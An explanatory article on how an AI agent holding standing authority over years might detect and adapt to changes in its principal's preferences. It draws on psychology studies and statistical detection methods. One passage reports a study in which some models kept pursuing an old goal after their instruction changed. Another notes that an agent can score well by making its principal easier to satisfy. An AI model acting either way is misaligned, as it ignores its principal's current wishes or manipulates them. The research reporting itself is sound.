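# How an AI agent should handle changes in its principal's preferences over years of delegation

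## What changes when someone delegates to an AI agent for years?

An AI agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that acts on a person's behalf. It can book a flight, for example, whereas an ordinary chatbot can only describe how to book one. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt to individual users, describes how an agent works as a loop. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action such as replying or calling an outside tool, observes the result, and updates its internal record before choosing the next action. A single errand takes a few turns of this loop, but some people now leave it running, and over several years what they want may change.

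A principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts, a term from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Standing authority is permission to act repeatedly without new approval each time. "Keep the house stocked and stay under 900 dollars a month" grants standing authority, while "order this kettle" authorizes only one purchase. A preference is a ranking of options that guides choice in some domain, such as direct flights over cheap ones. A value is a lasting commitment that explains many preferences. Someone who puts family before career will probably prefer short trips, free weekends and a job near home, and may lose those preferences if they stop putting family first.

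Software can act on a person's preferences only if they are in a form it can compute with. A reward function is a formal rule that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. Xu and colleagues describe how the agent chooses with π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ, pᵤ), the probability of an action a at time t, given the surroundings s, the agent's internal record h and the preferences p of user u. The agent estimates pᵤ from what the user has said (explicit preferences) and what it infers from the user's behavior (implicit preferences). People state their preferences too rarely for explicit ones to be enough, so designers rely heavily on inference. On this account, the best agent is the one whose actions earn the highest expected score under that user's reward function.

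In the notation, pᵤ has no time index, unlike the action, the surroundings and the record. The agent refines its estimate of pᵤ as data come in, but the formula doesn't allow pᵤ itself to change. That simplification does no harm over a weekend.

### Maya's five years

Maya, an invented principal, is a 34-year-old freelance designer who gives an agent standing authority over her household spending, travel and calendar for five years. On the first afternoon, she spends an hour answering questions about her preferences. She prefers cheap flights to quick ones, wants no meetings before nine, and sets a monthly spending limit. In the second year, she has a child. In the third, she gives up freelancing for a salaried job with her largest client. In the fourth, she is ill for several months. In the fifth, she comes to believe that flying is wrong wherever a train will do, because of the harm to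 the climate, and she intends to live by that belief.

The birth, the new job and the illness are life events, meaning changes in a person's situation that may change their preferences. Preference drift is a broader term for any change over time in what the principal wants, whether slow or sudden and whatever its cause. "Maya has changed" can mean that her circumstances, her priorities or her values have changed, and the agent should respond differently in each case.

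Maya, for example, travels once a month to the city where her client has its office. When she first hires the agent, her reward function for the trip starts at zero and subtracts the fare and 20 dollars for every hour of travel, so the best option is the one with the score closest to zero.

| Way to travel | Fare (dollars) | Hours | Score at the start | Score if the employer refunds the fare | Score if an hour weighs 40 dollars |
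|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | 320 | 3 | −380 | −60 | −440 |
| Flight with a connection | 200 | 8 | −360 | −160 | −520 |
| Train | 180 | 11 | −400 | −220 | −620 |

At the start, the flight with a connection is narrowly the better choice. Then Maya takes the salaried job, and her employer refunds the fare. Her aims and how she weighs them haven't changed, but the direct flight is now best because her circumstances have. Once the agent knows about the refund, it can rebook and tell her so. It has no reason to question her about what she wants from travel, and it would be a mistake to change its record of her preferences. For example, during her illness Maya spends months cancelling trips, ordering ready meals and clearing her evenings. If the agent records this as a preference for staying at home, it will mistake an effect of her illness for her taste and go on declining invitations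 after she has recovered.

Having a child changes Maya's priorities. She still wants to save money and time, and she has no new goals, but an hour away from home now matters twice as much to her. The agent doesn't know this new weight, and Maya may not know it either. The agent can estimate it from her next few choices, or offer her both flights and see which she takes. A rough guess is usually tolerable, since a wrong weight on one trip wastes some money or some hours and she can correct it the following month.

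Either the refund or the child could have led Maya to book direct flights. An agent that registers only the switch cannot tell which one did, and this matters if she leaves the job and pays her own fares again. The connection is then the better choice if she switched only because of the refund, but the direct flight is still better if she switched because of the child.

Maya's commitment about flying is a change in values, and the agent can't represent it by changing the numbers in the table. Suppose she overrides the agent and takes the train. Her employer pays, so the formula counts only travel time against the trip, and the train takes eleven hours. The formula can fit her choice only if Maya enjoys long journeys. An agent that concluded this would book her long layovers on every route without a train, even though she has a small child at home. The agent could represent the new value by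 raising a weight from zero if the formula already had a term for emissions, but it has none because nobody thought to ask about them in the first year.

So the agent should stop extrapolating here and ask her an open question. It also has to find out what else the commitment affects, since a value explains preferences in many domains. This one may bear on the heating, the groceries and the family holiday as well as on the monthly trip. A wrong guess about a value can therefore lead to mistakes in more areas than a wrong guess about the price of an hour.

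These categories apply to individual changes, and a single life event can bring several. Having a child changes the parents' circumstances (nursery hours, a third passenger), usually their priorities, and for some parents their values too.

### Why duration matters

Maya could change her mind within a week of hiring the agent. Over five years, she is much more likely to do so, and most of the checks that would otherwise catch the change become weaker.

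Over years of delegation, an agent can keep acting on preferences its principal no longer holds. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 435 works, defines an always-on agent as one whose behavior depends on state stored in earlier sessions, whether or not it runs continuously. An agent that starts every task afresh can't act on an outdated preference because it has no record of one, but an agent with memory can do so in several ways. A stored preference can silently fill in the default settings of a search. A login can keep working long after the user meant it to lapse. A summary from months ago can override newer evidence because the memory search ranks it higher. Maya's "cheap over quick" becomes something like a default setting in every flight search, one she last saw on the first afternoon. Ding and colleagues propose checking what permits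 each stored item to influence an action, where it came from, whether anyone can revise it, and whether the agent can undo what it did because of it. They find that researchers have worked more on accumulating and retrieving such records than on governing them or giving them up.

Errors also accumulate between reviews. Suppose the agent orders groceries weekly and Maya reviews the orders once a year. If one of her preferences lapses at a random moment in that year, the agent will place about 26 orders on average based on the old preference before she checks. With monthly reviews, it will place about two. Repeated errors are less serious than errors that affect what the agent learns. Xu and colleagues point out that a personalized agent works in a closed loop, in which its actions shape later interactions and the outcomes become data for its next estimate. If Maya doesn't bother to return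 the wrong brand of coffee, the agent may record it as one she likes.

Meanwhile Maya watches the agent less, which was the point of delegating. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a help page for Google's personal agent, tells users that active supervision is their most important protection. It also explains how to have tasks run automatically in the background, and warns that someone who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action. It is hard to see how a person could keep up that supervision for five years while using the product for its purpose. The agent asks for confirmation before certain actions, including purchases and outgoing messages. These prompts work well for catching plainly wrong actions but less well for catching outdated preferences, because Maya sees one flight at a fair price, and the prompt may not show her that the search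 ranked the direct flights far down the list.

By the fourth year, the agent has also shaped much of Maya's situation, including the airline where she has collected points, the nursery it shortlisted, and the friends she sees most because their calendars were easiest to match with hers. When it infers her wishes from how she lives, part of its evidence comes from its own earlier decisions.

### A changing principal and a straying agent

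The similar-sounding term "goal drift" refers to an agent's tendency to stray from an objective that stays fixed. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that ran a simulated stock portfolio for profit while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. It scored drift from 0 (all the money serves the assigned goal) to 1 (all of it works against the goal), and every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero. Maya's goal itself changes, so an agent could score zero by sticking to her old goal and still fail her. In another experiment, the researchers let the models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the instruction to call for minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Sonnet switched. When models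 took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after the goal had changed, most put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old holdings. Similarly, Maya's agent might book trains for her but keep renewing her airline membership. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, they were given the new goal in writing, which Maya's agent often won't have.

### What persistent agents do in 2026

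Agents of this kind reached ordinary consumers during 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 29, *Introducing dots*, presents dots as always-on agents. The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes a dot as having its own cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps, and says it learns more about the user's preferences the longer the two work together. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI's suggested uses include scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements, which are two of the three areas Maya hands over. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes "ongoing responsibilities" such as price tracking. A dot may notice that a television the user bought weeks ago now costs 300 dollars less, check the store's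 price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that subscribers in the United States can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet.

Google's agent began as Gemini Spark in May and became Tasks in October (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). Google made it free in six countries on November 17, as the company announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026). It phones businesses to book appointments, reviews past bills and shops under a spending cap that the user can set in advance. In one example from *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026), it traced a surprise electricity bill of 389 dollars to a heat pump that switched on at peak prices. Demand looks real.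 In late October, *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) noted that Meta's assistant Muse still led the App Store six weeks after launch, but that most people had no idea what to do with such tools.

The companies know that memory goes out of date. In June, OpenAI said that good memory for ChatGPT means carrying context forward, following preferences and staying current over time. Its example of staying current is a user who is planning a birthday party for next Saturday: "eventually, Sunday arrives." In a statement quoted by the technology site Thurrott, the company also conceded that its earlier saved memories often became stale, could contradict one another and relied on users to update them. The birthday is the easy case because it is a change in circumstances with a known date, whereas nothing in Maya's calendar shows when she turned against flying. Google's agent dates from May and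 OpenAI's from September, so nobody has yet used either for even a year.

Maya's agent therefore faces three problems. First, it has to detect that she has changed, using behavior that usually has more than one explanation. Second, it has to decide when to ask her again about preferences already on record, which is called re-elicitation. Each question takes up attention that she delegated to save, but if the agent doesn't ask, it keeps acting on old answers. Third, it has to account for its own influence on her, because it helps shape the choices it learns from. If its objective rewards satisfying her, it can score well by making her easier to satisfy.

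## How much do people's preferences change over months and years?

Suppose Maya's agent has recorded that she avoids crowds, and then she books a table at the loudest restaurant in town. The booking is probably an exception if such preferences typically last ten years, but it is fair evidence that she has changed if they typically last six months. To judge which is more likely, the agent needs a base rate, meaning how often people change that kind of preference over a given period. Researchers have measured how personality and preferences about medical treatment change over years, but the closest data on everyday preferences about food, crowds or planning cover three months.

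### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

Those data come from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tests whether AI models detect outdated preferences. The researchers wanted their simulated people's preferences to change about as often as real people's do, so they followed 160 participants for 13 weeks.

The participants filled in seven surveys, about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale and predicted their ratings in later surveys. Some preferences were concrete, such as spicy food, crowded places or hard exercise. Others were closer to values, such as taking risks, planning ahead or helping others at personal cost. Each participant also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated them. At the next survey, they reported whether the event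 had happened and rated the six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings and 960 reports on planned events.

Li and colleagues based their main estimate on the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had all six ratings in both surveys. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that test, 17.5% of events did (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved that far shifted by 3.64 points on average. The share rises to 45.7% with a two-point threshold and falls to 6.6% with a four-point threshold. An agent can also roughly estimate how often single preferences change. In the events that qualified, an average of 2.61 ratings moved by at least three points, so at least 7.6% of all the linked ratings moved that far within two weeks.

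Some of this movement is surely noise, because people answer differently when they are tired, read a question another way or click carelessly. Comparing these ratings with ratings from people whose planned event never took place would show how much. Li and colleagues do not report that comparison, or how consistent ratings are when nothing has happened. Their data would allow the comparison, because some planned events were cancelled or delayed, but they left those events out of the estimate.

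Suppose the events had no effect, and each rating had a 13% chance of jumping three points by accident, independently of the others. Two to five of the six ratings would then jump in about 17.8% of cases, which matches the real result. If the chance were 5%, the rate would be only 3.3%. At 13%, independent jumps would give about 2.2 moved ratings per qualifying event, fewer than the 2.61 that Li and colleagues found, which counts against pure accident. Real events could cause that clustering by shifting several tastes together, but so could a few participants who answered everything carelessly.

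The sample also differs from the people likely to hire an agent for years. Almost all participants were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They reported on experiences they had planned to have within two weeks, so the 17.5% is weak evidence about the effects of an unexpected illness.

The participants' forecasts could show whether people foresee changes in their own preferences. Economists use the term "projection bias" for overestimating how closely future tastes will resemble present ones. If the participants had this bias, their forecasts would show less change than their later ratings did. Li and colleagues point out that the dataset supports this test, but they don't report a result.

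### Passing states and lasting change

Even a real movement may not last, as with the evenings Maya keeps free while she is ill. Latent State-Trait theory, a standard framework in personality psychology, handles this by splitting each measurement into three parts:

observed score = trait + state + error

The trait is what stays the same about a person across situations, the state is what the present situation brings out, and the error comes from the measurement. Lasting preference drift is a change in the trait.

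In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the psychological variation in online writing comes from stable differences between people and how much occurs within each person. They took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, every post from a different community, and had the language model GPT-4o fill in questionnaires on personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk as if it were the person who wrote each post. Stable differences between people accounted for only 26% to 28% of the variation in scores. The rest was variation between posts by the same person, and values varied about as much as personality.

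The 26% is itself too high, because three posts per user are too few to average out chance. Even if each user's three posts had no more in common than posts by three strangers, the users' averages would still have a third of the variance of single posts, and an uncorrected calculation would put the stable share at about 25% (one third divided by one and a third). Harry and colleagues warned that their figure was probably an upper bound. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) corrected for this in the same data, and the stable share of five broad personality traits fell to about 1%.

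The other 99% mixes passing states with measurement error, so the result doesn't show that people have almost no lasting character. The error looks large. Harry and colleagues used two methods to extract features from each post, and the two sets of scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06. The users also chose where to post, and a person will sound different writing on a forum about suicide than asking about a pension. In earlier research on personality in daily life, which Harry and colleagues summarize, stable differences typically accounted for 20% to 40% of the variation.

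For Maya's agent, her messages from a single bad week are poor evidence of what she is like the rest of the time. Some psychologists describe a trait as the center of a range of states. On that view, Maya's swings between wanting company and wanting to be alone don't mean she has changed unless the center of the range has moved.

### Traits and values over years

To see movement in the center, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly for years. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined eight such studies from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 people in all. They estimated the average level of each characteristic at every age from 15 to 90. The table gives some of their results in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. The five-year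 column multiplies their yearly figure by five.

| Characteristic | Average movement per year, in either direction | Over five years | Net change from age 15 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people socialize | 0.032 | 0.16 | −0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.026 | 0.13 | +0.48 |
| How often people pursue leisure activities | 0.025 | 0.13 | −0.78 |
| Extraversion | 0.017 | 0.09 | −0.78 |
| How often people attend church | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
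| Importance of religion | 0.013 | 0.07 | +0.35 |

These changes are slow. A shift of 0.13 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 55th. The importance of religion, which is the closest thing to a personal value in this table, changed the least of the 32 characteristics that Wright and colleagues measured on a scale.

However, these figures describe the average person at each age, and opposite changes cancel out in an average. If half of a group became much more religious and the other half became less religious by the same amount, the average wouldn't change. Maya's agent can therefore learn from the figures which way people tend to change as they age, but not how much Maya herself is likely to change.

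Other panel studies give more information about individuals. Specht, Egloff and Schmukle (2011), in *Stability and Change of Personality Across the Life Course*, measured the personality of 14,718 Germans twice, four years apart. They found that some traits shifted after major life events. For four of the five traits, people's rankings relative to one another were most stable between the ages of about 40 and 60, an age Maya hasn't reached. Josef and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and Change in Risk-Taking Propensity Across the Adult Life Span*, studied how willing 44,076 Germans said they were to take risks. This willingness usually fell with age, but people's rankings were moderately stable, so those who were bolder than most tended to remain so, with many exceptions.

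The standard list of values is Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change*, tracked people's ratings of these values in four longitudinal studies. When one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. In one of the studies, people who had been through more life-changing events also changed their values more. So after Maya turned against flying, the agent should expect some of her other values to have changed too.

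### Treatment preferences

Many people write down in advance which treatments they would want near the end of life, so doctors have a practical reason to ask whether those instructions still hold. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed the research and found that preferences were mostly stable. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In ten of those studies, at least half the patients changed their preferences or their broader goals for care.

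Much of the disagreement may come from how often researchers asked. Murali and colleagues point out that the earlier reviews relied on studies with only two assessments a short time apart. Among the 15 better studies in their own review, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each additional assessment. But they counted a patient as unstable after a single change, so repeating the questions can only raise the total. If each follow-up had a 15% chance of producing an answer that differed from the first purely at random, one follow-up would show 15% of patients changing, and six would show 62%.

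Murali and colleagues found no link between the length of follow-up and the amount of change, though longer studies should find more change if patients were moving steadily away from their first answers. Fifteen studies are too few to settle the question, but the pattern looks more like fluctuation than drift. Several studies linked changes to recent hospital stays, distress, depression or a mistaken idea of the prognosis, which also suggests fluctuation. In a study of terminally ill patients that Murali and colleagues cite, the will to live rose and fell between assessments only 12 hours apart. In another, which assessed goals of care only twice over six years, fewer than a quarter of patients had changed their goals.

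Stability also depends on the kind of question. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* describes a small group of frail older people who rated six preferences three times over 24 weeks. At the start, 89% called it important to be comfortable, and 86% gave stable ratings on that question. Only 43% called it important to extend their lives, and 61% gave stable ratings on that. People may keep a preference more easily when it doesn't require giving something else up. If so, "cheap over quick" is among the less stable preferences in Maya's record, because it means giving up time to save money.

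### The end of history illusion

If Maya tells the agent which of her preferences will last, she may underestimate how much they will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The paper compares, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the same decade of life. At every age, people expected less change in their personality, values and everyday preferences than people ten years older remembered. In one experiment, people offered about $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, but only about $80 to see their favorite band of ten years ago play now.

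The method is weak because it relies on memory. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, the gap appears even when their predictions are accurate. Quoidbach and colleagues compared remembered personality change with the change measured in a panel of Americans tested twice, about a decade apart, and the amounts were similar. They had no comparable check for values or preferences.

A person can also expect to change without knowing how. Suppose Maya thinks she is equally likely to become more or less outgoing. Her best guess at her future questionnaire score is then her present score, so a researcher comparing the two would conclude that she expects no change. This can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears when researchers ask people directly how much they will change. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports the gap in British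 participants with both methods, for personality and for basic values.

Chinese participants in the same studies expected about as much change as they remembered. British participants saw their past selves as more distant than Chinese participants did, and people seem to use that felt distance to judge how much they have changed. This suggests that at least part of the illusion comes from how people look back. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* offers another explanation. Adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing over ten years and expected to stay that way, which roughly matches what one review of personality development found for that age group. Their forecast may have followed a reasonable belief about growing older.

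Wright and colleagues avoid the problem of memory by comparing people's beliefs about change with panel data. They asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, and the participants rated the five personality traits among the most stable. In the panels, the same traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, and sometimes more. The participants were judging people in general, so this isn't the same illusion, but it also suggests that someone's confidence that a part of them will last is weak evidence that it will. When Maya tells the agent never to book meetings before nine, the word "never" shows how firmly she holds the preference now, but it is much weaker evidence of what she will prefer in her fourth year.

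### A starting estimate for Maya's agent

After an ordinary new experience, such as a first climbing course, the agent could initially assume at most a one-in-six chance that several closely related preferences have changed a great deal. Noise probably accounts for part of that figure. The participants also picked the preferences they thought the experience was most likely to change, so the chance is presumably lower for preferences that have little to do with it.

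The two-week rate should not be extrapolated to longer periods. If 7.6% of preferences lapsed permanently every two weeks, 87% would be gone within a year, which is hard to reconcile with the patients whose goals mostly held over six years. Some of the movement must be noise, and some must reverse. The agent should therefore expect many brief departures from the recorded preferences and far fewer lasting ones, especially while Maya is ill, because treatment preferences follow health and mood so closely.

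Slow change is the better default assumption for Maya's values and attitude to risk, with more uncertainty after a birth, a serious illness or a change of career. None of these studies measures how much more uncertainty to allow. An estimate of how much money an hour is worth to her a year after becoming a mother would have to come from Maya herself.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the preferences Maya has delegated. The HorizonBench survey stops at 13 weeks. The long panels cover character, health and how often people go out, but not whether someone would pay 120 dollars more for a direct flight. Shops and airlines have purchase records that go back much further, but researchers can't use them to tell a new preference from a new circumstance, such as Maya's refunded fares. To fill the gap, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same everyday trade-offs for about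 five years, repeat some questions within days to measure the noise, and include people whose lives stayed much the same.

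## Can an agent infer a changed preference from behavior?

Maya's agent has a running record of her own choices, which the panel studies lack. Suppose she took a connecting flight on her first twelve monthly trips, then overrode the agent and took a direct flight on the next three. To estimate what she wants now, the agent could give older choices less weight, test for a sudden change in her choices, or infer a reward function that varies over time. Each method makes a different assumption about how people change.

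### Giving old choices less weight

The simplest method weights each past choice by γᵏ, where k is the number of trips since then and γ is between 0 and 1. If the agent counts all fifteen trips equally, direct flights have 20% of the total weight. With γ = 0.95 they have 27%, and with γ = 0.8 they have 51%. So the agent switches to direct flights after three direct trips with γ = 0.8, eight with γ = 0.95, and thirteen if it counts all trips equally. A low γ is right if Maya's preference has changed, but wrong if she was only rushed for a few months.

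Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this weighting into direct preference optimization, a common way to train a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. They model the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b at time t as

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a, t) − r(b, t))

where r is the reward function and σ converts any difference into a probability. The ordinary version has no t, so it treats a change of mind as noise. Son and colleagues simulated drift by labeling training pairs with one scoring model before a chosen date and a different one after it. When the change was recent and affected most of the pairs, the weighted version predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points better than the ordinary one. It did equally well when nothing had changed. Simply adding the date to each example made little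 difference.

In Son and colleagues' formula, the right γ depends on how much the person's preferences drift. More drift calls for faster forgetting, and the designer has to know a limit on the total drift in advance. Nobody has measured that drift for everyday preferences over five years. Drift also makes data less useful. Son and colleagues' upper bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data, whereas standard bounds for fixed preferences need only four times as much.

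Old data do lose value in practice. *WASP* (2026), which presents a method for continually adapting a language model to one user, measured how much samples of a person's earlier writing helped predict their later writing. The newest sample helped most and the oldest least. In one of the two datasets, the oldest sample had about half the newest sample's advantage over a stranger's writing, and in the other it had less than a tenth. The datasets were product reviews and research abstracts, so some of the decline reflects new subjects rather than new tastes.

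A single rate of forgetting suits few people, because they keep most of their interests while dropping others. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test for personal assistants, sorted 1,554 sustained patterns in real users' activity. In 77% of them the user kept returning to the same category, in 13% the interest faded, and in 8% a new one grew. An agent that forgot fast enough to detect the fading interests would discard good evidence about the lasting ones.

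In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) therefore made their agent's confidence decay at three rates. Without new support, confidence halves in about 69 days for a stable preference, a week for a preference tied to one context, and 33 hours for a passing goal. They chose these rates using simulated conversations of 12 to 20 turns, and the rates would not suit Maya, who books a family holiday once a year. Even at the slowest rate, the agent's confidence in what she likes would fall to about 3% of its starting level before her next booking.

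### Testing for a break

Down-weighting shifts the estimate, but it doesn't tell the agent whether or when Maya changed. Change-point detection does. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for every possible "run length", meaning the number of observations since the last change. After each new choice, the agent would do the following:

1. For each run length, predict the choice using only the data from that run.
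2. Raise the probability of the run lengths that predicted the actual choice well, and lower the others.
3. Allow for a new change. With a small probability called the hazard, the run length returns to zero, and otherwise it grows by one.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose the agent begins each run with no opinion about which flight Maya prefers. If the old run continues after twelve connections, her next three direct flights have probabilities of 1/14, 2/15 and 3/16. If a new run began just before them, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and their product is 140 times as large. Suppose also that the hazard, the chance of a change at any given trip, is one in 60, or one expected change in five years of monthly trips. Before the three direct flights, the odds were 59 to 1 against a change at that point. They are now about 2.4 to 1 in favor, and a fourth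 direct flight would raise them to 8 to 1. A base rate of change, if the agent had one, would be used to set the hazard.

Adams and MacKay tried the algorithm on measurements from a drilled well, three years of stock market returns, and a century of coal mining disasters. They assume that changes are abrupt and that the settings before and after a change are unrelated. That may be true of layers of rock, but Maya's old and new preferences are related. She still wants to save money after her child is born, and an agent that discarded everything it had learned about her would have to learn that again. A slow change might also never produce a clear break.

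### A reward function that varies over time

Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from behavior to a reward function that would explain it. Most versions assume that this function stays fixed. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, dropped the assumption in order to study mice, whose goals shift as they become thirsty, full or tired. They write the reward for being in place s at time t as

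rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜ u₁(s) + α₂,ₜ u₂(s) + …

Each u is a "goal map", which gives every place a fixed score, and each α is the weight of that goal at time t. Each weight equals its previous value plus a small random step, so the weights change gradually. The algorithm starts with random maps and weights. It fits the maps to the animals' movements with the weights fixed, then fits the weights with the maps fixed, and repeats until the results settle.

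The data came from two groups of ten mice that explored a maze of 127 points for seven hours. For the group that arrived thirsty, the method found one map centered on the water and another centered on the way home. Water was more rewarding when the mice entered, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The method was far better than versions with a fixed reward function at predicting movements that weren't in its training data.

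Maya's maps might be saving money, saving time and being at home. The birth of her child would appear as extra weight on the last two, which is a sensible way to represent a change in priorities. Her new belief about flying is harder to represent because none of those maps includes emissions. Maya also can't supply as much repetition as the mice did. Ashwood and colleagues needed more than a hundred trips through the maze, and they pooled about 200 similar trips from each group, so they could observe the same shift many times. Maya makes 60 trips in five years, and her shift after becoming a mother can be observed only once.

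Later versions change the assumptions about how goals shift. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaces gradual change with jumps between separate reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also lets earlier decisions affect later ones, and its model predicted animal behavior better than models without that history. Maya's choices depend on history too. She may stay with an airline because she has points there, and a model without history would treat this as a preference for the airline itself.

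Behavior alone can't show which assumptions about preference change are right. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behavior, and that letting them vary over time adds ambiguity at every time step. To address this, the paper favors explanations in which the reward function switches only a few times. An agent that assumes gradual change can therefore infer a gradual shift from the same behavior that leads an agent assuming few switches to infer a sudden one.

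*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a model infer the reward function from examples it receives while in use, so it doesn't need retraining when preferences change. The paper shows mathematically that adding response times to the data can identify a reward function that choices alone cannot. People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. But Maya may be approving bookings with a child on her lap, in which case a four-minute delay shows only that she was busy.

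### False alarms and late detection

Any of these methods can react quickly or cautiously. Suppose Maya normally rejects 10% of the agent's proposals, and the agent raises an alarm after a fixed number of rejections in a row. The table gives the average number of proposals between false alarms and the average number before the agent notices a real change.

| Rejections in a row that trigger an alarm | Proposals between false alarms | Delay if she now rejects 60% | Delay if she now rejects 20% |
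|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 110 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 9 | 155 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 17 | 780 |

An agent that makes one proposal a week and waits for three rejections notices the large change in about two months and the small one in three years. It raises a false alarm only once in 21 years if it tests one preference, but about every five months if it runs the same test on 50.

A better rule would add up all the evidence instead of waiting for an unbroken run, but even the best rule has a limit. The limit depends on how different Maya's behavior is before and after the change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, uses the standard measure of that difference, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

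D = the average of ln(probability after the change / probability before it)

taken over what she does after the change. For Maya, D is 0.75 if her rejection rate rises to 60%, and only 0.044 if it rises to 20%. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly ln(γ)/D, where γ now stands for the average number of observations between false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that start making things up, gives the reason. Each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and the detector has to collect ln(γ) units before it stops.

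At the false-alarm rate in the last row of the table, the formula gives a delay of about 12 proposals for the large change and 210 for the small one. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) shows the same relation in simulations, where the delay grows linearly with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only three proposals to the delay for the large change but 52 for the small one, which is a year of weekly proposals.

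Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested several kinds of memory on simulated conversations. With a memory that favored recent statements, the agent followed 85.7% of genuine changes but also accepted 41.2% of false ones, such as sarcasm and typing errors. With a fixed summary of the user, it followed fewer genuine changes (62.8%) and accepted fewer false ones (25.4%). Their own system followed 83.5% of genuine changes and accepted 8.9% of false ones. It had learned from labeled examples, and it could ask the user when it was unsure or limit a new preference to one context. When a user wanted something different in one setting only, it limited the preference correctly in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for a system that replaced old preferences with new ones. Language models wrote the conversations, so the figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting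 how often an agent would misread a real person.

### Three rejections in a row

Suppose the agent proposes three restaurant dinners and Maya rejects all of them. She rejects a proposal with probability 0.1 if nothing has changed and 0.6 if her preference has changed. Before the first rejection, the probability of a change was 0.05. If the rejections are independent once the cause is given, Bayes' rule yields

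0.05 × 0.6³ / (0.05 × 0.6³ + 0.95 × 0.1³) = 0.0108 / 0.01175 ≈ 0.92

Maya may also be short of cash this month. We assume this has a prior probability of 0.10 and would make her just as likely to reject a dinner. An agent that ignored this possibility would probably stop suggesting restaurants.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of three rejections | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 0.85 | 0.001 | 0.00085 | 0.03 |
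| Lasting change of preference | 0.05 | 0.216 | 0.01080 | 0.32 |
| Cash shortage | 0.10 | 0.216 | 0.02160 | 0.65 |

The probability of a lasting change falls from 0.92 to 0.32, though Maya's behavior is the same. The agent can be 97% sure that something has changed, but it can't tell from the rejections what it was. More rejections wouldn't help while the shortage lasts, because both causes make rejections equally likely. After ten rejections, the shortage is still twice as likely as a lasting change, just as it was before the first. If the shortage isn't on the agent's list of explanations, the agent will also be very confident in the wrong answer.

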